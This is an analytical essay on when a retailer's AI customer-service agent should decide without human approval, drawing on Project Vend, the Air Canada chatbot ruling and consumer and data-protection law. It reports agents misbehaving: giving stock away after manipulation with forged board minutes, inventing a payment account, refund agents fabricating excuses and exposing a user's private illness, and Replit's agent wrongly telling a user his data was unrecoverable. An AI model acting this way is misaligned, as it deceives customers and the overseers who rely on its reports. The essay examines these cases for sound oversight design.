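How long a mistake goes unnoticed can matter more than the amount lost each time. Suppose the retailer's agent issues 300 refunds a day, averaging $30, and one in ten is wrong because the agent misread a new rule. The retailer loses $900 a day. If the accounts staff find the problem after 30 days, it has lost $27,000. If an employee checks 20 randomly chosen refunds every day and recognises the wrong ones, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one on the first day.

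The person who notices an agent's mistake is often the person it harmed. For a time, the agent in Project Vend told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. A customer who followed this instruction would at best have seen the payment fail and at worst have paid a stranger. The shop might have reimbursed the customer, but only after the customer had discovered the loss and complained. Lemkin was in a similar position, since the data that Replit's agent lost was his.

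A company that looks only at its own accounts will miss its customers' losses. A wrongly refused refund even improves its results. The retailer needs to record the customer's loss separately from its own, and it can reasonably be stricter about decisions where the customer bears the loss from the agent's errors. Contracts can also shift losses to customers. According to Blaze Media, Wells Fargo and Citi have told customers that anyone who lets an AI agent into their account accepts responsibility for its mistakes.

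### A shop that repeated its mistakes

Project Vend shows how small concessions add up. For about a month in the spring of 2025, the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, talked to customers over Slack, the office chat system, and set the prices, which it could change at the checkout without approval. Employees of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

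Claudius handed out discount codes when customers pressed it, and let other customers use those discounts to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them, so it offered them for less than they had cost. When an employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius praised the point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

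The shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost.

A human clerk who sold a cube too cheaply would probably stop after a colleague pointed it out, but Claudius agreed with the criticism and kept selling too cheaply. Unless the company changes an agent's instructions or tools, a correction in one conversation may have no effect on the next. An agent's mistakes also vary less. If 50 clerks read an ambiguous refund rule, some will get it right, but one model handling every refund may misread the rule the same way each time.

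The experiment's second phase went better. Anthropic used newer Claude models and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes an Anthropic chart that shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October onwards. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better tools and fixed procedures. Claudius could always see what the shop had paid for an item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve its purchases.

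Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive, partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. Seymour rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite Seymour's management.

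The retailer should group discounts, refunds, store credits and free replacements together on its list, because all of them give the customer something of value, and an agent that can't grant one may grant another. If the retailer limits refunds to $50 but lets the agent issue store credit freely, the limit won't protect it much.

### What customers can talk an agent into

Many of Claudius's losses began when a customer asked for a better deal. Anthropic's employees mostly did this for fun. In November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who pressed Claudius even harder. The paper's columnist Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished.

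Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then Stern let nearly 70 journalists into the chat channel. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another made up a company rule and told Claudius that it was violating the rule and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set all its prices to zero. It also bought a live fish and bottles of wine, which the newsroom received for free. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

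People at first approved Claudius's purchases and later let it spend up to $80 at a time without asking, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. A limit on purchases does not stop an agent from giving the stock away.

After a week, the newsroom received a newer model, with Seymour in charge. This version refused to lower its prices until the journalist who had invented the Soviet vending machine came back with forged documents. The documents included minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Seymour and Claudius discussed them, accepted the board's decision and made everything free again.

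The journalists were invited to break the shop and risked nothing by trying. The model also had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers to its users, and the companies behind the experiment suspect that its behavior drifted from its goals as the conversations grew longer. Few of a retailer's customers will forge board minutes to get a cheap item, but a person who makes a living from false refund claims has a stronger motive than the journalists did and can try the same story on many retailers.

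How far customers can exploit a decision depends mostly on where the agent gets its facts. The agent can look up when a parcel arrived, so lying about the date won't help. But to find out whether the vase in the parcel was broken, it has to rely on what the customer writes or on a photograph, which she could have faked. A human clerk has the same difficulty. For each decision on its list, the retailer should therefore note whether the deciding fact comes from its own records or from a customer who stands to gain from the decision.

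### When the customer sends an agent

By October 2026, customers might also be using AI agents to ask for refunds. On September 8, Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent that can send e-mails, book travel and negotiate for its user. Americans downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026). Tom's Guide's *I scoured Reddit for Muse AI use cases* quotes a user who wrote that Muse had cancelled a home internet contract through Verizon's online chat and obtained $75 for the inconvenience. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a woman who uses a different agent says she got $250 back for online purchases that she previously wouldn't have bothered to return.

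Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, warns that customers' AI agents will search refund policies for ambiguities and make so many claims that they could overwhelm a business. He gives no figures, and he is an executive in customer-service technology, an industry that could sell defences against these agents. Most of the public evidence is stories from satisfied users.

Claims should still increase when customers' agents do the work. Suppose 1,000 customers could each claim $15 from the retailer, but doing so takes half an hour. If 5% of them bother, the retailer pays $750. If their agents do it for them and 60% claim, it pays $9,000. The customers may be entitled to all of it. The Stanford economist Neale Mahoney told CBS News that companies depend on friction to keep forgotten fees and payments. A retailer that has relied on customers giving up will pay more even if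 its own agent makes no mistakes.

Some agents will also lie. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes an experiment published by Vals AI, which tests AI models. Six agents tried to get a passenger a refund for a cancelled train after the 28-day deadline. She had told them to try everything possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons why she couldn't complete her bank's identity check, including that she was abroad. Claude Fable 5.1 found a family illness in her private e-mail and wrongly gave it as the reason for the late claim. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight in twelve simulated weeks.

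None of the agents got the refund. Each model had only one run, so the results don't show how often a given model would behave this way. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), the system prompted agents to continue after they had finished a run, which may have encouraged persistence. A separate AI model wrote the replies from companies and authorities.

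The bank in the experiment received 152 messages but opened no disputes, largely because the agents could not complete its identity check. A requirement like this can hold however many requests arrive, but an agent using its own judgment may eventually approve one it should refuse. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly accepts 2% of invalid claims and judges each attempt afresh. A customer who makes an invalid claim 20 times has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, and with 50 attempts the chance is 64%. The real chance would be lower if the agent could see its earlier refusals or tended to give the same answer to the same claim. But a customer's agent can also change its story between attempts, as Gemini did.

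Amazon blocked Muse from its site, alleging that it did not identify itself as an AI agent, whereas Shopify arranged for Muse to use its checkout. An agent blocked from a company's website can still reach the company in other ways, such as by phone. One Muse user in the Tom's Guide article had it phone his home insurer in a human-sounding voice, get through the automated menus and hand over the call when a person answered.

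### The retailer's decisions, rated

The table below applies the five questions to the retailer's four kinds of decisions, and to a fifth that we found by breaking down the tool for customer details. Each row assumes that the agent has made the wrong decision. The agent has the same invented limits as before, so it can redirect only orders still in the warehouse and can refund up to $50.

| Decision | Can the retailer undo it? | How large is the loss? | Who notices, and when? | Who bears it? | Can it repeat? |
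|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | It can send a correction, which may come too late | Usually small, but without a ceiling | The customer, after relying on the answer | The customer, then the retailer if it compensates her | Yes, for everyone who asks the same thing |
| Change a delivery address | Only until the parcel leaves | The value of the order | The customer, when nothing arrives | The retailer, if it sends a replacement | Yes, if thieves discover a weak identity check |
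| Refund $50 or less | Rarely worth trying | At most $50 | Accounts staff, perhaps weeks later | The retailer | Yes, hundreds of times a day |
| Close an account | Yes, if the retailer keeps the data | Order history, store credit and future sales | The customer, at her next login | Mostly the customer | Less often, because few customers ask |
| Change the account's e-mail address | The address yes, but not what a thief does with it | Whatever the saved card can buy | The customer, perhaps from her card statement | The customer, the retailer or the card company | Yes, for any customer whose details a thief has |

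Changing a customer's e-mail address can let a thief take over the account, even though no money moves and an employee can reverse the change in seconds. Suppose a thief has bought a list of customers' names and zip codes, which would be enough to pass the identity check in Yao and colleagues' simulated retailer. He writes to the agent as one of these customers, says he has lost access to his old e-mail account and gives a new address. After the agent updates the account, he requests a password reset on the website and receives the link. He can then log in, buy something with the saved card and have it delivered wherever he likes. The confirmations go to him, so the real customer gets no warning.

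The agent takes part only in the first step. An auditor who reads that conversation will find a polite customer, a completed identity check and a correctly executed request. To rate this decision properly, the retailer has to consider what someone could do next in parts of the business the agent never touches. Patel lists address changes among the actions that often need stricter approval, along with refunds, discounts and order cancellations.

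Changing a delivery address poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because a thief who redirects one parcel gets only that parcel. The retailer could let the agent handle ordinary address changes and treat expensive orders differently. It could also be suspicious of an address change if the account's e-mail address changed the day before.

If the retailer keeps closed accounts for 60 days, a wrong closure would annoy the customer and take an employee a few minutes to reverse. The retailer would then have a better reason to require approval for e-mail changes than for closures, although most people would expect the opposite.

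It would be a mistake to turn the answers into points and add them up. The e-mail change would score well for reversibility because the retailer can easily reverse the entry, and this would partly hide the theft the change makes possible. For small refunds, the low loss per case could outweigh the bad answers to the other questions, even though a repeated error can cost thousands of dollars before anyone sees it. ITWeb recommends considering the cumulative total for this reason. It also points out that an agent can pay the same refund twice if a payment request times out and the agent tries again without checking whether the money went through.

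### A published scheme with two questions

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme for the financial industry, the Decision Delegation Matrix. It has one scale that combines a decision's consequence and reversibility, and another for how well someone can verify the decision independently.

| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
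|---|---|---|
| Higher consequence, less reversible | People decide, and AI helps mainly with finding and preparing information | AI may recommend or prepare an action, but a person must sign off |
| Lower consequence, more reversible | A person checks the AI's output before use | AI carries out selected actions, within limits and with monitoring and rollback |

For many decisions, the matrix and the five questions give similar results. An agent can tell a customer where her parcel is on its own, because a mistake would have small consequences and software can check the answer against the tracking record. If a customer asks to change her e-mail address and has verified her identity with only a name and a zip code, a person should decide, because that verification is weak and a mistake would have serious consequences.

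The matrix has no separate place for decisions that are small but irreversible, or large but reversible. A $40 refund, for example, is cheap but hard to get back, while closing an account is serious for the customer but easy to reverse if the retailer keeps the data. Someone using the matrix has to decide whether consequence or reversibility matters more, so two managers could put the same decision in different rows. If they answered a separate question about each, they would at least see why they disagreed.

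The matrix also doesn't account for how often the agent repeats a decision. A single $40 refund with good verification belongs in the lower right-hand corner, where the agent may act without approval. Sisodia requires limits and monitoring there, which would help, but a business can't set them sensibly without knowing how many refunds the agent issues. The matrix doesn't distinguish between losses to the company and losses to its customers either, even though a wrongly frozen bank account hurts the customer first.

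The five questions, however, leave out verification. They cover how soon someone would notice a mistake, while Sisodia's matrix includes whether someone can confirm beforehand that the decision is right, which can prevent the loss. Before changing an e-mail address, for example, the retailer could send a code to the phone number already on the account, and a thief with only a name and a zip code would fail the check. Under the matrix, an employee would still have to sign off because the consequences remain serious. A retailer using the five questions could instead consider whether the remaining risk justified the cost of that employee's time.

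Neither approach has a record of preventing losses. Sisodia assembled the matrix from existing research and reports by banks and regulators, and calls it a synthesis rather than a standard. Sisodia also leaves the question of whether measures of this kind predict safe deployment to future research. The retailer can still use the idea of verification in its list. For example, it should list a refund for shoes that the warehouse has scanned as returned separately from a refund for a vase that the customer says was broken, even if both cost $40, because it can verify the return of the shoes in its own records.

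## Liability, and decisions that need a person

According to the retailer's ratings, a customer who relies on a wrong answer bears the loss unless the retailer compensates her, which it may be legally required to do. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for a wrong answer from its chatbot, and lawyers and journalists were still citing the case in 2026.

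### Air Canada's bereavement fare

On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, according to his screenshot, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

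Moffatt paid full price for both flights and applied for the reduction before he flew home. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from Rivers's summary, though some news reports attribute it to the airline. He considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

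Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, or know which part to trust. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that the company owed him a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

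The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what he had paid and what it calculated he would have paid at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The itemised prices in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, because Rivers made two addition errors of C$10 each, one of which led him to wrongly correct one of Moffatt's figures.

### How far the ruling reaches

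The case sets little precedent. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicts that the rules on AI and corporate liability will probably not come from small claims. Rivers decided the case from documents, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In his blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman calls the ruling an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

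The chatbot was also very different from a current AI agent. As far as the decision shows, it could describe the refund policy but not pay a refund. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked.

To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) interprets the ruling more broadly than its reasoning supports, as making companies liable for whatever their AI systems state on their behalf. The decision mentions no evidence from Air Canada that it had checked its chatbot's answers. A retailer with test results and a record of the errors it had corrected would have a defence that Air Canada never tried. The retailer might still lose, since Rivers also wrote that a company is responsible for all the information on its website.

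Two later disputes ended without a ruling, one over Cursor's invented login policy and the other with a car dealer, BMW Toronto. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, Zack Giacomelli, a customer, got a text from "Quinn" offering him $27,162.79 for his car. He asked for $28,500, and Quinn replied that the team would consider it. Then a salesperson called to say that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made a mistake, and that the real offer was $20,000. The dealer agreed to pay the original amount after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

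Under Canadian law, the Air Canada case gave Giacomelli less certain support than Jalopnik suggests. Moffatt had spent money because of what the chatbot told him, while Giacomelli had only expected to receive some. Giacomelli would probably have needed to show that he had a contract, and under ordinary contract law a counteroffer, such as his request for $28,500, usually ends the original offer.

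The dealer's sales manager said that Quinn was only supposed to pass on offers made by people. Such an internal rule doesn't necessarily free a company from a commitment. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the company may have to keep a promise if it led the customer to believe that whoever made the promise had the authority to make it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* adds that even a promise that doesn't bind the company can still be misleading, or support a claim by a customer who relied on it.

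This weakens the protection the retailer gets from its $50 limit. The refund tool will reject a $200 payment, but the agent can still promise a customer $200 in writing. If she throws the broken vase away because of that message, the retailer may have to pay. The retailer needs to limit what the agent promises as well as what it pays.

Mondaq's article also warns that a customer may use the chat to dispute a charge or cancel a contract, which can start a legal process with a deadline. If the agent sends a friendly reply but never passes the message on, the company may miss the deadline without knowing it existed.

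### What the regulators expect

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, is more explicit than the Canadian tribunal. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A retailer might recover some of its losses from the supplier under their contract, but it can't send the customer to the supplier.

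The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the CMA's guidance is not legally binding. But a business that breaks the consumer law behind it risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate its customers.

One example in the guidance is refunds, where a business should design its agent to respect customers' statutory rights as well as the company's returns policy. Otherwise, the agent can break the law by following its instructions. Yao and colleagues' simulated retailer, for example, allows only one return per order. If a British customer bought two lamps in one order, returned the first and then found that the second was faulty, an agent applying that policy would refuse a return she is legally entitled to. Testing whether the agent follows the policy would not reveal the problem, because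 the policy itself is wrong.

The Competition and Markets Authority is less clear about how much human checking it expects, but it seems to want regular audits and quick corrections, and to leave businesses to decide which refunds an employee should approve first. It tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent decides correctly, which sounds like approval in advance. In its refund example, however, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers, which a company can do after paying the refunds.

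FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, has told firms to prepare procedures for AI agents that act beyond what their users intended, according to PYMNTS. Since May 2025 businesses have also been able to buy insurance through Lloyd's of London against claims over a faulty AI product, though this doesn't change who is responsible for mistakes.

### When the law limits decisions without a person

Liability rules let a company give an agent final authority but make the company pay for the agent's mistakes. A few other rules restrict the authority itself. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces its wording, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

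The article makes exceptions if automating such a decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant couldn't have gotten an explanation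 from either company, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

On this reasoning, what the approver does matters more than what the approval step is called. If the retailer's employee rejects nearly everyone the agent advises her to reject, the agent's advice may count as the decision. How often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes is a separate, empirical question.

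The UK has since changed its version of the article. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026), the new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, and allow such decisions under certain conditions, whereas the old rules prohibited them with some exceptions. A company must tell people about significant decisions about them, let them object to and challenge those decisions, and provide human intervention on request. The earlier prohibition still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

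While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. In the cases that matter to a retailer, the change is smaller than this suggests, because the EU already allows automated decisions under a contract or with consent, with similar safeguards. The main difference is that an EU company must first qualify for one of these exceptions. It may struggle to show that automation is necessary for the contract if its employees could assess the same applications, so it would often need the customer's explicit consent.

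British companies still lack some of the detail. The data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on draft guidance until May 29, 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer and expected a statutory code of practice to take effect in 2027. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on September 30, 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

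The EU's AI Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI, but not answering customers' questions or refunding their purchases. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and the system's design must allow them to override or stop it. They don't have to approve each credit decision beforehand. The EU has postponed the requirements for such high-risk uses until December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

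### A right to reach a person

A California law instead gives customers access to an employee but doesn't specify who must make the decision (text in CalMatters' *AB 1609*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a Californian customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. The company must not present its chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would think it was.

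A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can sue, so a customer who waits in vain gets nothing under the law. An earlier, stricter version gave companies five minutes instead of 15 and required them to set up a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone.

The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support. It doesn't require that this person be able to reverse what the AI agent did, so a company could comply by connecting the customer within ten minutes to someone who repeats the AI agent's refusal. Restaurant Dive reports that a separate California law on food delivery also requires platforms to connect customers promptly with a person when automation can't solve their problem.

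These laws may still make agents more expensive, because the company has to keep enough staff available for customers who ask for a person. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS. The retailer's agent could still work alone at night, since the 15-minute rule applies only during business hours.

### The retailer's decisions under these rules

The retailer can now check its four kinds of decisions against the law. As a fifth, for comparison, suppose it starts to offer payment in instalments and allows the agent to refuse applicants.

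| Decision | Main legal risk if the agent is wrong | EU and UK rules on automated decisions | EU high-risk duties from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | A misleading statement that the customer relies on | Do not apply to general information | No |
| Change a delivery address | The retailer still owes her the goods | Will rarely apply | No |
| Refund $50 or less | Refusing a refund to which she has a right | Unclear for a refusal, more likely to apply if the agent has profiled her | No |
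| Close an account | Ending a contract, or wiping out store credit, against her wishes | Probably apply if the retailer starts the closure, not if she does | No |
| Refuse credit | Refusing unfairly or without proper reasons | Apply | Yes |

According to the ICO's *What is ADM?*, the UK rules on automated decision-making apply if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. An agent that tells a customer where her parcel is makes no decision about her, and one that sends the parcel to the address she asked for is carrying out her own decision.

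A refused refund is harder to classify. Losing $40 would not significantly affect most people's lives, but a decision can have a legal effect whatever the amount, and a customer with a right to return her water bottle could argue that the refusal affects her rights under the contract. Her argument would be stronger if the agent refused because it had classed her as a likely fraudster from her past claims, particularly if it then refused all her other requests. The retailer can reduce the risk at little cost by letting an employee reconsider any refusal when the customer objects. Granted refunds don't raise this problem because customers have no reason to contest them.

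The retailer should list account closures requested by the customer and those initiated by the company separately, even if they use the same tool. A customer who asks to close her account gets what she wanted, provided the agent has understood her and she is who she claims to be. If the retailer's software flags her account for suspected abuse and the agent closes it, the company has made a decision about her, and Europe's data protection authorities give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect.

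Credit is the clearest case. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the British draft guidance also covers access to credit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making, including profiling*. In the UK, the agent may refuse an application on its own if the retailer provides the safeguards. In the EU, the retailer must first qualify for an exception, and from December 2027 it must also appoint people to oversee the system. Neither UK nor EU law always requires an employee to approve the refusal beforehand.

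If the retailer operates only in the United States, Article 22 doesn't apply, but California's rule applies if the retailer is large enough. American credit law gives rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons, whether a person or a program rejected them, so the retailer can't let an agent decide credit applications if nobody can explain its refusals.

The law therefore lets the retailer give its agent final authority over most of these decisions. A company that complies with the law can still ask whether it morally owes its customers a human decision.

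### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, makes a general argument for keeping people in control. It ranks agents by how much control a person hands over and argues that the risks to people grow with each step. A system that only chooses between prepared replies can do little harm, but one that writes and runs its own code, without limits set by a person, could do almost anything its computer allows. The paper concludes that nobody should develop this kind of agent. As a warning, it cites a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

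The retailer's agent is not fully autonomous in this sense. It can use only the tools the retailer has connected, and the refund tool rejects anything above $50. Mitchell and her colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't apply to it, but their reason still does, because the retailer gives up some control and accepts some risk when it stops requiring approval for small refunds.

But more risk doesn't always justify keeping control. The retailer also takes a risk when it first lets a new clerk issue refunds unsupervised, and it accepts this because a clerk can lose only a limited amount in a day. The missile example is convincing because a mistake could have killed millions and nobody could have undone it. A mistaken $40 refund does little harm and can be undone, so the retailer would have to compare the cost of mistakes with the cost of checking.

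An argument based on harm also weakens as agents make fewer mistakes. Some people would want a person to make the decision even if the agent were more accurate than the clerks. They might argue that someone must be answerable for the decision, that the person affected must be able to contest it, and that customers never agreed to let a machine decide.

### Someone must be answerable

If a clerk wrongly refuses a refund, her manager can ask her why, correct her and, in a bad case, dismiss her. An agent has no job or money to lose. If an agent wrongly refuses the refund and everyone at the company blames the agent, nobody is accountable to the customer.

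The Air Canada case shows that a company can be liable in this situation, but liability is a weak way to hold it accountable. The airline paid C$812.02, an amount no individual there would have noticed. Sean Callagy, a lawyer who co-founded an AI company, proposes a stronger approach in IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*. He says a business should write down what its AI may do by itself, and name a person who reviews decisions that could seriously affect someone and has the authority to reverse them.

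The retailer could make its head of customer service the owner of the agent's refund decisions. She wouldn't see every refusal, such as the one for a particular water bottle, but she already answers for the work of 50 clerks without seeing most of their refusals. We accept this because she hires and trains the clerks, reads the complaints and can change the rules. She needs the same control over the agent's instructions and limits, and the power to switch it off, because otherwise the company is only choosing in advance whom to blame.

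The owner may be able to explain an agent's decision from its records, which can show which order it looked up and which rule it applied. Often a clerk asked for her reasons would remember no more than that. The agent's own account deserves less trust than the records. Replit's agent, for example, told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his data when he could.

Another objection is that respect for an applicant for credit requires a person to consider her circumstances. A named owner who never reads the application doesn't do this, and neither does a clerk who must follow a score without exceptions. The objection therefore supports human decisions only where the human has some discretion. It is a good reason to keep people involved when a customer has suffered a bereavement or a sudden loss of income, but it has little force when the warehouse scanner has already confirmed a return.

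For routine decisions, a named owner can be the answerable person without making each decision herself, if she has real control over the agent.

### The person affected must be able to contest the decision

A customer can object before a clerk decides, for example by explaining that her parcel arrived late because the courier lost it, and the clerk may change his mind. She can also object to an AI agent during the conversation, but it may not understand why her case is unusual, and she may have nobody else to convince.

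Letting customers appeal to an employee can meet this concern. European and British rules on automated decisions similarly let a company automate many decisions as long as the person affected can contest them afterwards. For an appeal to work, the customer has to know that the company made a decision, why it did so and where to object, and the employee must be able to overturn the result. California's law guarantees that many customers can reach a person, but it doesn't require that this person be able to help them.

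Appeals also come after the harm. This doesn't matter much if the retailer can pay a refused refund two days later. But if closing an account erases the order history, winning an appeal won't bring the history back. Contesting such a decision helps only before the agent acts, so the premise supports prior approval, or at least a delay during which the customer can object.

An appeal process helps only the customers who use it. Suppose the agent refuses 100 valid refunds of $40 in a month, and an employee corrects every refusal that a customer appeals. If only 30 customers appeal, the retailer keeps the $2,800 it owes the other 70. The customers who don't appeal may be those with the least time or confidence. The retailer should therefore audit a sample of uncontested refusals and refund any customers who were wrongly refused.

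With these additions, an appeal can meet the premise for small refunds and address changes. It has one advantage over prior approval, because an employee who approves refusals before they go out usually hasn't heard the customer's objection.

### Customers have not agreed

Even with a named owner and a working appeal, a customer can still object that she chose the retailer but was never asked whether an AI agent should decide about her refund. The retailer may mention its agent in the terms and conditions, but hardly anyone reads these, so accepting them is poor evidence of agreement.

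Part of the complaint is about deception, since Giacomelli thought he was negotiating with a salesperson. The Competition and Markets Authority wants businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. A retailer can easily do so, but telling customers about the agent doesn't give them a choice about dealing with it.

Customers don't normally choose who decides their cases. They don't consent to a particular clerk, a call centre in another country or the software that blocks returns after 30 days. A company could hardly operate if it needed consent for each of these, so anyone who would require consent for AI agents has to explain why they are different. One possible reason is that many customers expect a person to be able to make an exception and would have shopped elsewhere if they had known that nobody could. If so, consent matters more when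 the agent has the last word than when an employee can overrule it.

The retailer could offer a real choice by letting customers ask for a person at the start, without paying more or waiting much longer. If the person takes three days and the agent takes a minute, choosing the agent shows that the customer is in a hurry, not that she accepts the agent's authority.

### What customers say they would accept

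Surveys give some idea of how many customers would let an AI act on its own if a company asked them. Avaya's *What Your Customers Really Think About AI Agency* reports answers from 558 US adults in an online panel in September 2026. Avaya sells customer-service software, including tools for AI agents, so it has an interest in the results. The survey asked people to choose any number of actions they would let an AI take without asking them again at the time.

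| Action | Share who would authorise it in advance |
|---|---|
| Start a refund when the customer is eligible | 41% |
| Change the customer's contact or profile details | 40% |
| Handle a return or send a replacement | 35% |
| Move an appointment to another time | 33% |
| Make a purchase within a spending limit | 8% |

The gap between refunds and purchases is probably too large for the choice of panel to explain all of it. People seem far more willing to let an AI get money back for them than spend it, though most still did not choose the refund.

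They were more cautious when asked a more general question. A third preferred to approve every action, 20% preferred to set rules or limits, and 22% would not let an AI act for them at all. Fewer than 1% chose to let the AI decide independently. Avaya acknowledges that the two questions measure different things. People may accept an agent for a task they can picture but reject the same freedom as a general principle. A company that cited only the 41% could argue that customers are ready for agents, and one that cited only the figure below 1% could argue that customers reject them.

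Neither question covers the retailer's most controversial decision, which is finding a customer ineligible for a refund. The refund question is only about whether an AI may start a refund for a customer who is eligible. The approval it measures is also the customer's, whereas in the retailer's case an employee approves. Someone could gladly let an AI collect money a shop owes her and still insist that a person handle any refusal.

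*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026), an academic survey of 289 US adults who had used AI, found a similar preference for limited authority. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task per area. People were more willing to hand over tasks in travel and communication than in physical health, mental health and professional work. In their written answers, many were happy for an AI to do much of a task if a person stayed involved, oversaw it or had the final say.

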